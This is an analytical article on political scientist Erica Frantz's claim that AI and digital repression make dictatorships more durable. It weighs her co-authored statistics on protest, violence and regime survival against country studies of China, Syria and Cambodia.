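# Erica Frantz on how AI and digital technology strengthen autocracies

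## Erica Frantz and the argument of "The Digital Dictators"

Erica Frantz is a political scientist at Michigan State University who studies how authoritarian regimes govern, how long they last and what brings them down. Her main contribution to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and political freedom is *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that she wrote with Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright. They argue that digital technologies, above all AI, now help dictators prevent protest and stay in power. Their leading example is China. Many people had expected the internet and social media to weaken dictators instead. Frantz has written nearly all her work on the subject with co-authors, who share credit for its claims.

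### Career and co-authors

Frantz took her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2008. According to her CV (Frantz, 2022), she then spent three years as a political analyst at the Institute for Physical Sciences in Virginia, became an assistant professor at Bridgewater State University in 2011, and moved to Michigan State in 2015. Weir (2025), in *PLS Associate Professor Erica Frantz named Kettering Research Fellow*, credits her with eight books. Two from 2018 cover most of her general thinking on dictatorship: *Authoritarianism: What Everyone Needs to Know*, which she wrote alone, and *How Dictatorships Work*, written with Wright and Barbara Geddes, a political scientist at UCLA. In the most recent, *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright argue that leaders who personally control their parties tend to destroy democracy from within.

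When the essay came out, Kendall-Taylor directed the Transatlantic Security Program at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, and Wright was a professor of political science at Pennsylvania State University. Parts of their argument predate their interest in AI. In 2014, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor wrote several pieces on the growing danger that revolts pose to autocrats, and Frantz also published a journal article on how dictators combine repression with rewards.

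Since then her public work has moved towards personalist rule, meaning rule by one leader whom neither party nor colleagues can restrain. She discussed it in a video that the Kettering Foundation (2025) released. At the Tokyo Forum in November 2025 she sat on a panel about whether economic growth still leads to democracy. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit of May 2026 had several sessions on AI, but the programme lists her at a different one, "Authoritarianism and Democracy in Practice". AI does not come up in her long podcast interview of February 2026, Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat*, though she offers a "hunch" there that social media has made parties less useful to politicians, who can now reach voters directly. None of this is a new statement on AI, and her documented position is still mostly the one from 2020.

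### Regimes, leaders and repression

An autocracy is a political system whose rulers do not gain and keep power through free and fair elections. Frantz and her co-authors use "dictatorship" and "authoritarian regime" as synonyms for it. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the basic rules, formal or informal, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies.

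They use Iran as an example. It has had no democratic period since 1925, but it has had two regimes. The monarchy lasted until 1979, under a father and then his son. Clerics then took power, arrested much of the old elite and set up a system that had passed from one supreme leader to another by the time the article appeared. A regime can therefore survive a change of leader, and another autocracy can replace it when it ends. "Regime collapse" means the end of one authoritarian regime, whatever follows it. "Durability" means how long such a regime lasts, which researchers usually measure by its yearly risk of collapse.

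These definitions underlie the Autocratic Regimes Data Set, which grew out of Geddes's 1999 classification. It covers 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people, and records when each began and ended, how it fell, how violent the fall was and what came next. Estimates of how long autocracies last depend heavily on the definition used. Geddes and colleagues calculate that researchers who count changes of leader as changes of regime understate the stability of autocracies by about half. Those who count only democratizations overstate the survival of autocracies by 100 percent, because more than half of all collapses since the Second World War led to another dictatorship. The data set won a prize in comparative politics in 2015, and its authors later extended it to 2017.

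The remaining terms concern methods of control. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020), a working paper that appeared a month after the essay, defines digital repression as the use of new technologies, mainly the internet, social media and AI, to repress citizens and keep political control. It distinguishes this from digital capacity, which is what a state is technically able to do, whether or not it does so. High-intensity repression is visible state violence such as torture and political killing. Co-optation is a gentler method, in which the regime keeps people loyal by giving or withholding benefits.

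### From coups to protests

The argument starts from a change in how dictatorships fall. Of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, coups ousted roughly a third and protests about 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9 percent of collapses and protests for 23 percent. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, 60 percent of all dictatorships faced at least one antigovernment protest of 50 people or more between 2000 and 2017. Rulers who feared coups used to overpay the security services or move powerful people from post to post so that none could build a following. The authors think today's rulers have adapted to the threat of protests and now concentrate on keeping crowds from forming.

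Protests bring down dictatorships about as often as they used to, and their share of regime collapses has grown because coups against regimes have become rare. Protests unseated about 32 regimes (16 percent of 198) in the earlier 55-year period and, by the essay's count, ten between 2000 and 2017. Both rates are a little under 0.6 a year. Coups fell from about 1.2 a year to about 0.2. A dictator would still be right to worry more about protests than coups, but the figures don't show that protests have become more dangerous to regimes. They also leave out any coup that replaced one leader with another from the same ruling group, since the regime survived by the data set's definition.

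Elections removed 19 of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, nearly twice as many as protests did. Frantz and colleagues nonetheless describe protests as "tied with elections" for first place, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's count. They argue more convincingly that many of these elections came during or after mass protest campaigns, as in Guinea in 2010 and Egypt in 2012. That seems right, but it means that calling protest the primary threat depends on giving protesters part of the credit for election results. They do not say how many of the 19 elections fit this pattern.

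The decline in coups after 2000 may be one phase of a cycle, which is another reason for caution. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* draws on more than 2,000 regimes of every kind from 1789 to 2016. It finds that the ways regimes break down have moved in cycles, and that coups were among the most common over the whole period. Frantz and her co-authors' count stops in 2017.

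### Cheaper than the Stasi

If crowds are the danger, a ruler needs to know who might organise one. For most of the twentieth century that took people. The Foreign Affairs essay opens with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which by 1989 had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million. They tapped telephones, opened letters at post offices and reported on families. The authors put the ratio at one spy for every 66 citizens. (That works out at about 240,000 people, so it must rest on a narrower count of informants than the one they give elsewhere.)

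Few dictators could build an organization like the Stasi, which had to recruit thousands of people, train them and keep them loyal over decades. The essay gives a ratio of one to 5,090 for Iraq under Saddam Hussein and one to 10,000 for Chad under Hissène Habré. North Korea, at one to 40, is the exception.

Digital tools remove this limit, the authors argue, because a government can buy the software and train a small group of officials to use it, often with Chinese help. By 2020 the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei had deployed surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. Israeli companies had sold spying software to governments including those of Angola, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, and American firms had exported facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Software can read messages and follow people's movements without being paid a wage. The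 saving grows if citizens come to assume that the state is watching, since they may then censor themselves.

This is plausible, though the essay compares numbers of people and gives no prices or budgets. The Chinese system it describes also still needs considerable staff. Frantz and colleagues call its censorship a joint operation between government monitors and technology and telecommunications companies. A small, poor dictatorship could get something quite different for its money. It can certainly shut down the internet, which takes little skill, but it is less clear whether it can make good use of large amounts of surveillance data.

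### What the tools do

Frantz and colleagues describe seven uses of digital tools, and AI matters much more to some than to others.

Censorship is the most familiar method. China filters the internet through the Great Firewall, and during the 2019 Hong Kong protests it removed subversive content from the mainland internet almost at once. AI can sort through far more text and images than human censors could, and block whatever the regime dislikes. If filtering fails, a government can shut off the internet altogether without using AI, as Iran did nationwide during the protests of November 2019.

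The authors regard AI surveillance, which lets a regime identify its opponents, as the most significant development. The Chinese Communist Party collects tax returns, bank statements, purchase histories, and criminal and medical records. Analysts can then use AI to search these records for patterns that suggest who is likely to dissent, so police can detain people before they have organised anything. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained more than a million Uighurs, gates with facial recognition surround whole neighbourhoods, and the software determines who may pass and whom the police will detain on sight.

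"The Digital Dictators" also argues that better information lets a regime pick its targets, and so reduces the need for the indiscriminate repression that can provoke a backlash. Xinjiang fits awkwardly with this claim, because the detention of a million people from one ethnic group is not closely targeted. A regime can use the same tools to single out one organiser or to control an entire population, and the essay does not explain what leads it to do one or the other.

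Digital tools also give rulers information they have long struggled to get, because they cannot trust their own officials and frightened citizens keep their opinions to themselves. Beijing often leaves complaints about local corruption on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, because the leadership can use the posts to judge how its local officials are performing. The working paper cites research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, which found that the Chinese government uses digital tools to anticipate events that unrest might form around, and acts before the unrest spreads.

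A regime that can't silence criticism can drown it out with other content. "The Digital Dictators" gives the example of Russia, where the Kremlin floods the internet with favourable stories and competing versions of events until readers are distracted or no longer know what to believe. In 2020, people and simple automated accounts did most of this. The authors expected AI to add individually tailored messages and deepfakes, which are forged audio, video or images realistic enough to discredit an opponent.

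Digital technology also changes co-optation, because linked government databases let officials grant or refuse benefits to individuals, from bus passes to jobs. The Foreign Affairs essay's main example is China's social credit system. According to the essay, the regime uses AI to analyse personal data and compile scores. People with good scores get discounts on energy bills and faster travel applications, while those whom the state deems "untrustworthy" can lose access to flights, trains or deposit-free apartment rentals. This passage deserves more caution than the rest, and it is safer to read it as the authors' interpretation of press coverage at the time than as an established account of how the system works. The authors call the system "nascent", the working paper supports a similar description partly with articles from Business Insider and Time, and neither text documents a single national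 score for every citizen.

Finally, autocracies use digital tools to imitate democracy. Chinese officials run online polls and consultation sites, including a portal whose name the essay translates as "You Propose My Opinion". A 2014 study by the political scientist Rory Truex suggested that taking part improved the party's image among less educated citizens. The regime gains goodwill and some information without having to share power.

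Much of this list concerns the internet rather than AI. Shutdowns, online portals and a decision to leave some Weibo posts alone would all be possible without AI. The argument that AI in particular strengthens autocracies rests on censorship and surveillance, plus a forecast about propaganda.

### Why digital autocracies should last longer

If protest is the main threat to modern dictatorships and digital tools make it easier to prevent, then regimes that use those tools should survive longer. The tools can also help a ruler watch his own officials, which makes him harder to betray, and ration benefits precisely, which gives him more ways to secure loyalty. The Foreign Affairs essay "The Digital Dictators" says, with little hedging, that digital autocracies have become "far more durable than their pre-tech predecessors and their less technologically savvy peers."

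That sentence contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that technology has made dictatorships last longer than those of the past, and showing this requires ruling out everything else that has changed since the Cold War. The second is that heavy users of digital repression outlast other dictatorships of the same period. Strong regimes may simply buy more technology, so that possibility has to be ruled out too. Near the end of the essay, the authors write that AI and other innovations have "indisputably" strengthened the grip of authoritarian regimes. The same three authors are more careful in the working paper, where they report that greater digital repression and longer-lasting rule "go hand in hand" but that they cannot establish whether one causes the other.

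## What the authors' statistics show about protest, violence and survival

In their working paper, Frantz and colleagues tested statistically whether digital repression is associated with less protest, with more or less state violence, and with a lower risk of regime collapse. The first two tests gave fairly clear answers, but the third, on which the claim about durability depends, did not.

### Six questions for country experts

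The data come from the Digital Society Project. It belongs to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large research project that asks specialists on each country to rate its politics year by year. Frantz and colleagues built their index of digital repression from the answers to six questions:

- how far the government deletes political posts on social media
- how comprehensively it monitors political content there
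- how often it shuts down social media
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks websites for political reasons
- how widely people use social media platforms that the government or its agents wholly control

A separate index of digital capacity has four items: cyber security staff and resources, the technical ability to shut down the internet, the technical ability to filter it, and the staff to enforce rules on online content. The tests cover 2001 to 2017.

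None of the ten items in the index measures AI. An expert who rates a government's monitoring as comprehensive may be thinking of advanced software or a large staff of censors, and a government that cuts off the internet every month can score high without either. North Korea has the highest average score. The Tunisian dictatorship that protesters overthrew in 2011 ranks third, and South Sudan ranks fifth, three places above China. The authors regard China as the leader in AI surveillance, so the index is clearly measuring something else. Their claim that AI in particular strengthens dictatorships therefore rests on examples, most of them Chinese.

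The six items move together closely, with a reliability score of 0.943 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The ratings can be this consistent without being accurate, because an expert who thinks of a government as repressive may give it high scores on all six items without having followed each one.

Frantz and colleagues checked the index against two outside counts of internet shutdowns and one outside rating of political filtering, and the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.25. V-Dem's own item on internet shutdowns did little better. Frantz and colleagues suggest that the outside counts include many local shutdowns, such as India's in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts think mainly of capitals and big cities. They may be right, but the correlation between the two outside counts is also only 0.24, so it isn't clear which source is wrong. Still, all three tests depend on this index, and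 the outside data do little to confirm it.

### Digital repression and protest

For protest, the authors used the Mass Mobilization Project's records of antigovernment protests with at least 50 participants. In their sample, 58 percent of the yearly observations include at least one such protest, and 94 percent of regimes faced one at some point. (The essay's figure of 60 percent of all dictatorships looks like a share of years mistaken for a share of regimes.)

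The main test compares each regime with itself in years when it uses more or less digital repression. This controls for lasting differences between countries that might explain why some have both heavy censorship and few protests. The authors also use the digital repression score from the year before the protests, because a score from the same year would partly reflect their outcome. An expert who rates Tunisia for 2011, for example, knows that protesters overthrew the regime that year and that online controls then loosened. The models also adjust for digital capacity, population, time in power, time since the last protest, the use of online media and the general rise in protest over the period.

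A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, is associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point lower chance of any protest in the following year. A regime with the average 58 percent chance would drop to about 53 percent. The authors also report a 6 to 10 percent reduction in the number of protests, measured on a compressed scale (the square root of the logarithm of the count) because a few countries have enormous numbers of protests. On the original scale, the average estimate is about a fifth fewer protests for a regime that has roughly one a year, which is a larger reduction than the published 6 to 10 percent.

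The result is negative in all the models the authors report, and it stays negative when the index is built from the V-Dem ratings in several different ways. Its size is much less certain. Linear models in the appendix give reductions of 12 to 35 points in the yearly chance of protest, several times the headline figure. Some of the stricter models narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one model of protest counts is far from it. This is partly because less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes. The rest comes from differences between regimes, which a within-regime comparison excludes by design.

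A government that tightens its control of the internet probably also takes other repressive steps, such as banning organisations or jailing their leaders, and these could explain why fewer people protest. To test this, Frantz and colleagues added 20 further variables one at a time, including torture, political rights and freedom of association. In the strictest version of this check, the estimate remained statistically significant with 18 of the 20 variables, but not with trade or judicial independence. This makes the obvious alternative explanations less likely, though it can't rule out a factor nobody measured.

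The authors' own example, Cambodia, shows how hard it is to separate causes. Thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. One internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook that August, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than 40 internet cafés. The government also used brute force. According to the working paper, the movement began to die off by July 2014. The government's "Cyber War Team", which monitors online opposition, dates from late 2014, and its law on control of the telecommunications industry from late 2015. Both came too late to explain why the movement started to fade, but they may have helped to stop it reviving. Cambodia had 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017.

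The trend over time doesn't clearly support the argument about AI. If AI were driving the effect, one would expect it to grow as the technology improved. Between 2001 and 2017, the effect on the number of protests grew, but the effect on whether any protest took place shrank.

### Digital repression and violence

Digital repression could plausibly either reduce violence or increase it. If censorship and monitoring stop crowds from forming, a regime has less reason to shoot protesters and avoids the anger that shootings provoke, so digital repression would replace violence. But monitoring also helps the police identify the most dangerous opponents, which makes violence easier to use, and a regime may then use more of it.

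To decide between these predictions, the authors used V-Dem's index of physical violence, which covers torture and political killings by the government. Because levels of violence change slowly, they compared year-to-year changes in violence and digital repression, and found that the two rise together. This holds when they adjust for digital capacity and online activity, leave out years of civil war, or use other measures of state violence, including ones based on reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. A rise in digital repression also helps predict a rise in violence the next year, while a rise in violence does not predict a rise in digital repression. The size of the effect varies widely between measures, and it falls to about a third of the main estimate in models that also account for existing levels of repression and violence.

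Dictators who stepped up digital repression also tortured and killed more, on average, in the short run. This is hard to reconcile with the Foreign Affairs essay's suggestion that self-censorship can make physical repression unnecessary, though that may be true for many citizens.

The digital repression may not cause the violence. A government that decides to crush its opponents may start with quick and easy measures, such as blocking websites, and move on to torture it had planned from the beginning. Digital repression would then precede and predict the violence without causing it.

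The evidence for better targeting is even weaker. Frantz and colleagues interpret the joint rise as a sign that regimes use digital tools to apply violence more precisely. But their violence index measures how much a government tortures and kills, not who the victims are. A rise is equally consistent with a secret police that selects its victims carefully and one that beats anybody it finds near a demonstration.

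They rely on Anita Gohdes's research on Syria for the claim about precision, and on an example from Egypt, where the government put software on dissidents' phones that let it read their email and follow their movements, then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. This is a believable account of targeting, but the violence index does not include arrests.

### Digital repression and survival

The authors compared regimes' survival in two ways, and the answer depends on which comparison a reader trusts. The pooled comparison is between regimes that use more digital repression and regimes that use less. In that comparison, scoring one unit higher on the index is associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average risk of 3.7 percent.

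This difference in annual risk adds up over time. If the risk of falling stayed constant at 3.7 percent a year, 69 percent of regimes would survive ten years (0.963 to the tenth power). At 2.4 percent, the rate with heavier digital repression, 78 percent would survive. Heavier digital repression would therefore help nine or ten more regimes in every hundred survive the decade.

The estimate is fragile. Its margin of error runs from almost zero to about 2.4 points. When Frantz and colleagues tried two other common methods (probit and linear probability models), they found no statistically significant effect. In the appendix, the authors mark the favourable estimate as significant in the table but call it insignificant in the text below.

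The within-regime comparison estimates what happens when the same regime increases its digital repression, which is closer to what a dictator deciding whether to buy software would want to know. The estimated reduction is about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another within-regime model estimated an increase, but very imprecisely.

State strength may be part of the explanation, since a state with skilled staff and working institutions may last longer whatever it does online. In the pooled model, digital capacity is associated with a larger reduction in the risk of collapse (about 2 points) than digital repression is. In the main within-regime model, capacity is still associated with a lower risk, but repression is not.

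The authors concede in the appendix that their results offer "little support" for the idea that digital repression lowers the risk of collapse. They attribute this to the small number of collapses, and add that the pooled estimate would probably become significant if the sample were twice as large and the pattern stayed the same. The pattern might not stay the same, but they are right that there are too few cases. With only 35 collapses, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so the weak results don't show that digital repression is useless to dictators.

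The estimated effect on protest is too small to explain a drop of about 1.3 percentage points in the yearly risk of collapse. Protests brought down ten regimes between 2000 and 2017, a yearly risk of a little under 1 percent. The headline estimate is that digital repression cuts the chance of a protest by about one twelfth. If collapses through protest fell in the same proportion, the yearly risk would drop by less than 0.1 points. Even on the generous assumption that protest also lay behind all 19 collapses through elections, the drop would be only about 0.2 points. To lower the risk by close to 1.3 points, digital repression would have to work mostly through other channels, such as the control of officials, or reduce protest by much more than the headline estimate.

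The number of collapses differs because the authors use different periods and samples. The essay's 44 covers every regime that fell between 2000 and 2017. The survival test starts in 2001 because collapses in 2000 have no earlier digital repression score, and the working paper's main text reports 41. Missing data on other variables reduce this to 37 in the appendix. The authors then exclude the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which leaves 35.

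### What the authors told the public

Little of this uncertainty reached the wider audience. The essay's phrase "far more durable" goes well beyond the working paper's results. Three years later, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor wrote in a chapter for *Digital Repression* (2023), an e-book edited by Chris Ogden and Olivia Hagen, that their research shows digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable". They cited the working paper, but didn't mention that in its abstract they and Wright had described the same finding as relatively small and statistically insignificant. By writing "making", they also claimed a causal effect that the three had said they could not establish.

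Both publications instead make a simple comparison between dictatorships that collapsed and those that survived. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had higher average levels of digital repression. Timing alone could produce part of that difference. A regime that fell in 2003 has scores only from the first years of the century, when governments everywhere did less online, while a surviving regime also has scores from the years up to 2017. The five regimes with the lowest averages, in Liberia, Ghana, Georgia, Haiti and Mexico, all ended between 2000 and 2004. The average level among dictatorships rose only modestly over the period, so timing probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Capacity may account for more of it, because the survivors also scored higher on that.

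The essay also reports that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then. Neither the essay nor the working paper explains how the authors calculated these figures. No dictatorship founded after 2000 could have reached its 25th year by 2017. The later figure must therefore either include years in power before digital tools spread, as in China or North Korea, or project a lifespan from the recent rate of collapse.

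Projecting from a yearly risk of 3.8 percent would give a similar number, an average life of about 26 years. The rate of collapse fell from about 3.6 regimes a year before 2001 to about 2.4 a year between 2000 and 2017, and roughly one fewer coup a year accounts for most of that difference. Digital surveillance of officers and officials might have helped to prevent some coups, but the authors did not test that.

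### Later tests

No journal seems to have published the working paper, and no one seems to have directly replicated its survival test. The nearest later study of protest is Kuznetsova and Tolbert's *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023), which uses the same protest records for 151 countries from 1990 to 2020 and a V-Dem index of government efforts to censor the internet. Between 1990 and 2010, non-democracies had more protests as more of their people went online. Between 2011 and 2020 that link disappeared, although mobile phone subscriptions were still associated with slightly more protest. Kuznetsova and Tolbert think authoritarian governments learned to control the technology, which fits the account of adaptation given by Frantz and her co-authors.

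The direct evidence on censorship fits less well. Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that censorship played a minimal role. Growing internet access was associated with more protest to about the same extent at most levels of censorship. They suggest that people use virtual private networks to get around the blocks, and that propaganda and distraction may help a regime more than filtering does.

Kuznetsova and Tolbert's result does not straightforwardly contradict the working paper, because they asked whether censorship weakens the effect of internet access, whereas Frantz and colleagues asked whether more digital repression goes with less protest in the same regime a year later. Kuznetsova and Tolbert's censorship index also leaves out the monitoring of social media. The direction of the small effect they found is hard to interpret, because they state that higher index scores mean a freer internet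 and then discuss the result as if higher scores meant more censorship. Their study still casts doubt on the idea that blocking and filtering are enough to prevent protests.

Other researchers have used cross-national data to study different questions. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, examined online disinformation as a defence against rival elites in 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014. They point out that regime insiders, rather than crowds, oust most authoritarian leaders. The preprint *Digital Authoritarianism* compares the tactics of different kinds of government and doesn't test whether those tactics keep anyone in power.

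Better data on digital repression are now available for a new survival test. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) combines eight Digital Society Project items for 2005 to 2024. Five of them are also in Frantz and her co-authors' index, and the other three cover false information from governments and parties and arrests for online posts. A new test would also require extending the record of regime collapses, which stops in 2017 in Frantz and her co-authors' version. It would still test digital repression in general, since none of Feldstein's eight items measures AI either.

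## What country cases and other researchers' studies show

Several single-country studies examine what happens when police acquire new tools, which cross-national ratings can't show. One of these studies measures AI directly.

### Liberation technology

Frantz and her co-authors were arguing against an earlier optimism about digital technology, best known from *Liberation Technology* (Diamond, 2010), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*. Larry Diamond, a Stanford scholar of democracy, used the term "liberation technology" for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. In one of his examples, text messages helped bring more than a million people onto the streets of Manila within four days in January 2001, and the president of the Philippines fell from power. In another, online outrage in China in 2003 over Sun Zhigang, a young man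 who died after a beating in custody, led the government to close more than 800 detention centres for migrants.

Diamond described a Chinese censorship system with 50,000 internet police and a quarter of a million paid commenters, and he warned that Iran and others had recently made significant gains in repression, partly with equipment from Western companies. He wanted democracies to ban such exports. He wrote that technology was "merely a tool" and that people, organisations and governments would decide who won. He admitted that technology had not protected Iran's Green Movement, the mass protests against the disputed election of 2009, from bullets and clubs. But he predicted that the political awareness and capacity to mobilise that Iranians had gained online would eventually bring down autocracy there.

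Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, including Frantz, date the peak of optimism about digital technology to the Arab Spring in the early 2010s, when social media helped protesters remove the rulers of Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. Their essay and Diamond's article both describe a contest in which dictators and their opponents use the same technology. Diamond thought either side could win, but ten years later Frantz and her co-authors thought the dictators were ahead.

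### Cambodia

Frantz and her co-authors use Cambodia to show how a dictatorship can gain an advantage from digital technology, but events offline could explain much of the fall in protests there between 2014 and 2017.

The count starts from a high point after the 2013 election. In January 2014 security forces shot dead at least four people during a strike by garment workers. In July the opposition ended its boycott of parliament in return for promises of electoral reform, which removed its main reason to march. The government later drove one opposition leader into exile and, in September 2017, arrested another. That November the Supreme Court dissolved their party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party. The ban came too late to explain most of the decline, but the pressure leading up to it began early enough to do so.

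Cambodia's opposition was also still strong despite digital controls. It won more than 40 percent of the vote in local elections in June 2017, a few months before the government destroyed it by arrest and court order. Online monitoring may have helped keep people at home, but the government evidently did not think it was enough.

### Targeted killing in Syria

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, separates digital control from other forms of repression more carefully by comparing regions of Syria where the government allowed different levels of internet access. She argues that a government can learn whom to attack by leaving the internet on and monitoring what people send. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government loses that information and its violence becomes less selective.

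Gohdes combined records of killings by the regime between 2011 and 2015. In an early presentation of the results, Gohdes (2014) reported that about a quarter of killings in provinces with full broadband access were targeted. Where the government slowed or cut the internet, more of the violence was indiscriminate. In a later summary in a CPH Tech Policy Brief, she adds that digital surveillance mattered less where the regime could rely on traditional intelligence, for example because it had forces on the ground.

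This is better evidence of targeting than the violence index that Frantz and colleagues used, but it has limits. Even with full internet access, three in four killings were untargeted. Gohdes observed internet access and inferred surveillance from it. The regime also chose when to cut the connection, and often did so during large offensives, when its violence would probably have been less selective anyway. The Syrian evidence supports the essay's claim that digital tools help a regime choose its victims, but it comes from a government at war whose methods involved little AI and included forcing detainees to hand over their Facebook passwords.

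### More arrests and less welfare in China

China is a peacetime test case. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) starts from the problem, common to all dictators, that citizens hide what they think. If a ruler can't tell radical opponents from people with moderate grievances, it makes sense to spend on welfare and public services for everybody, to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

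Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that reached some places earlier than others. Its first phase, which the Ministry of Public Security completed in 2005, connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police. The second phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had the system and counties that did not have it yet.

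After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more in counties with the system. A second method, which adjusts for the previous year's spending, gives 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but by about 31 million yuan less than it otherwise would have, while security spending grew by about 29 million more. After the second phase, counties with cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year; the average for all counties was 0.13. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide.

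These results fit the finding of Frantz and colleagues that digital repression and physical coercion rise together. They fit less well with the essay's prediction about co-optation, which is that digital tools will let rulers hand out benefits more precisely. Xu finds instead that the ruler needs to hand out less. Both could be true, since Xu can't rule out that some benefits became more targeted. Xu does not measure whether protest fell. Also, the Golden Shield was mostly databases and cameras, and only later incorporated AI.

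### Facial recognition and unrest

The most direct test of AI is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They matched 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition, including 28,023 awarded by police and other security agencies. They found that unrest leads the police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

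That makes it harder to answer the second question, whether AI reduces unrest. If troubled places buy more AI, a simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful. Beraja and his co-authors got around this by using the weather, which the police do not control. Weather affects how likely unrest is, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers asked whether the same conditions lead to less unrest in prefectures (administrative areas made up of several counties) whose police already have more AI.

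One additional standard deviation of police AI cuts the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. When police have bought cameras along with the AI, the effect falls by at least half. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies made no significant difference, which suggests that the result is not simply due to some places being richer or better run.

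This is the best evidence that AI itself helps an autocracy to control unrest, but it is narrower than the headline suggests:

- The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, though it passes the usual 5 percent threshold when the authors adjust for differences in population.
- Only about a quarter of the recorded events are protests. The rest are demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The authors report similar results for each type.
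- AI seems to dampen surges rather than lower the usual level of unrest. In average weather, the baseline coefficients imply about 0.15 fewer events a quarter for a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, against an average of 2.4. With the full set of controls, that difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The study also supports the essay's claim that software replaces informers and policemen. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their recruits did desk work. But the counties Xu studied spent more on security after they got the Golden Shield, even though their budgets excluded most of the system's cost. Digital surveillance may need fewer patrol officers without making repression cheaper overall.

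Beraja and his co-authors think autocracy also helps AI develop, because firms that won politically motivated police contracts went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers. But they expressly deny that China's political stability has so far rested mainly on AI. They measured unrest, and a government can face a good deal of unrest without being in danger.

### Why less protest need not mean longer rule

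A formal model helps explain why the evidence on protest can be stronger than the evidence on survival. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) consider a government and an opposition group that act at the same time. The government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can organise, while the opposition decides how much to put into organising. New technology makes both easier.

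The government falls with probability (1 − S) × G, where S is the probability that it stops the group in its early stages and G is the probability that a group that survives those stages brings down the government.

The government represses more when it expects more organising, but the opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression (S), both because it makes repression easier and because the government has to prepare for an opposition with better tools. The opposition's organising (G) can rise or fall, because organising becomes easier but also less likely to succeed.

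A hypothetical example shows what this means for a government's survival. Suppose S is 50 percent and G is 20 percent, so the government has a 10 percent chance of falling. If new technology raises S to 60 percent and G stays the same, the risk drops to 8 percent. If the technology also raises G to 30 percent, the risk rises to 12 percent, even though the government suppresses more groups as they form than it did before.

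The essay's claim about preventing protest follows from this model's basic logic, but its claim about durability depends on the details. Dragu and Lupu also show that a government does better if it can admit the technologies that help it and block those that mainly help its opponents. China does roughly this with its internet, which is a reason to expect digital repression to work better there than in a country that can't be so selective. But the model assumes that preventive repression works and that more of it works better, which some critics doubt.

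### The problem of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no amount of computing power will let a dictator pick out future opponents from a whole population. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. If the police set it low, they harass innocent people and cause resentment, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Since active dissidents are rare, even a very accurate system will mostly flag people who are not dissidents.

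Their example is a city of one million people, ten of whom are real threats. If a system with 99 percent accuracy catches 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else, it will probably find all ten. It will also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the figure of 99 percent. If the system clears 99.999 percent of innocent people, it produces about ten false alarms, and half of the people it flags are real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore wrong to conclude from arithmetic alone that better technology can't prevent the flood of false alarms. They need to show that nobody can predict dissent that accurately, and they have good reasons to think so. People change their slang, leave their phones at home and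 move to private chats once they know what the police look for. Local officials distort the data to please their superiors. A person's decision to join a protest may also depend on events that haven't happened yet.

A dictator might also find the less accurate system useful. It narrows a million people to a list of 10,000, whom the police can question or watch without arresting them all. The Stasi's informers also produced many false alarms. A regime willing to detain a large part of an ethnic group, as China was in Xinjiang, may not care much about mistakes.

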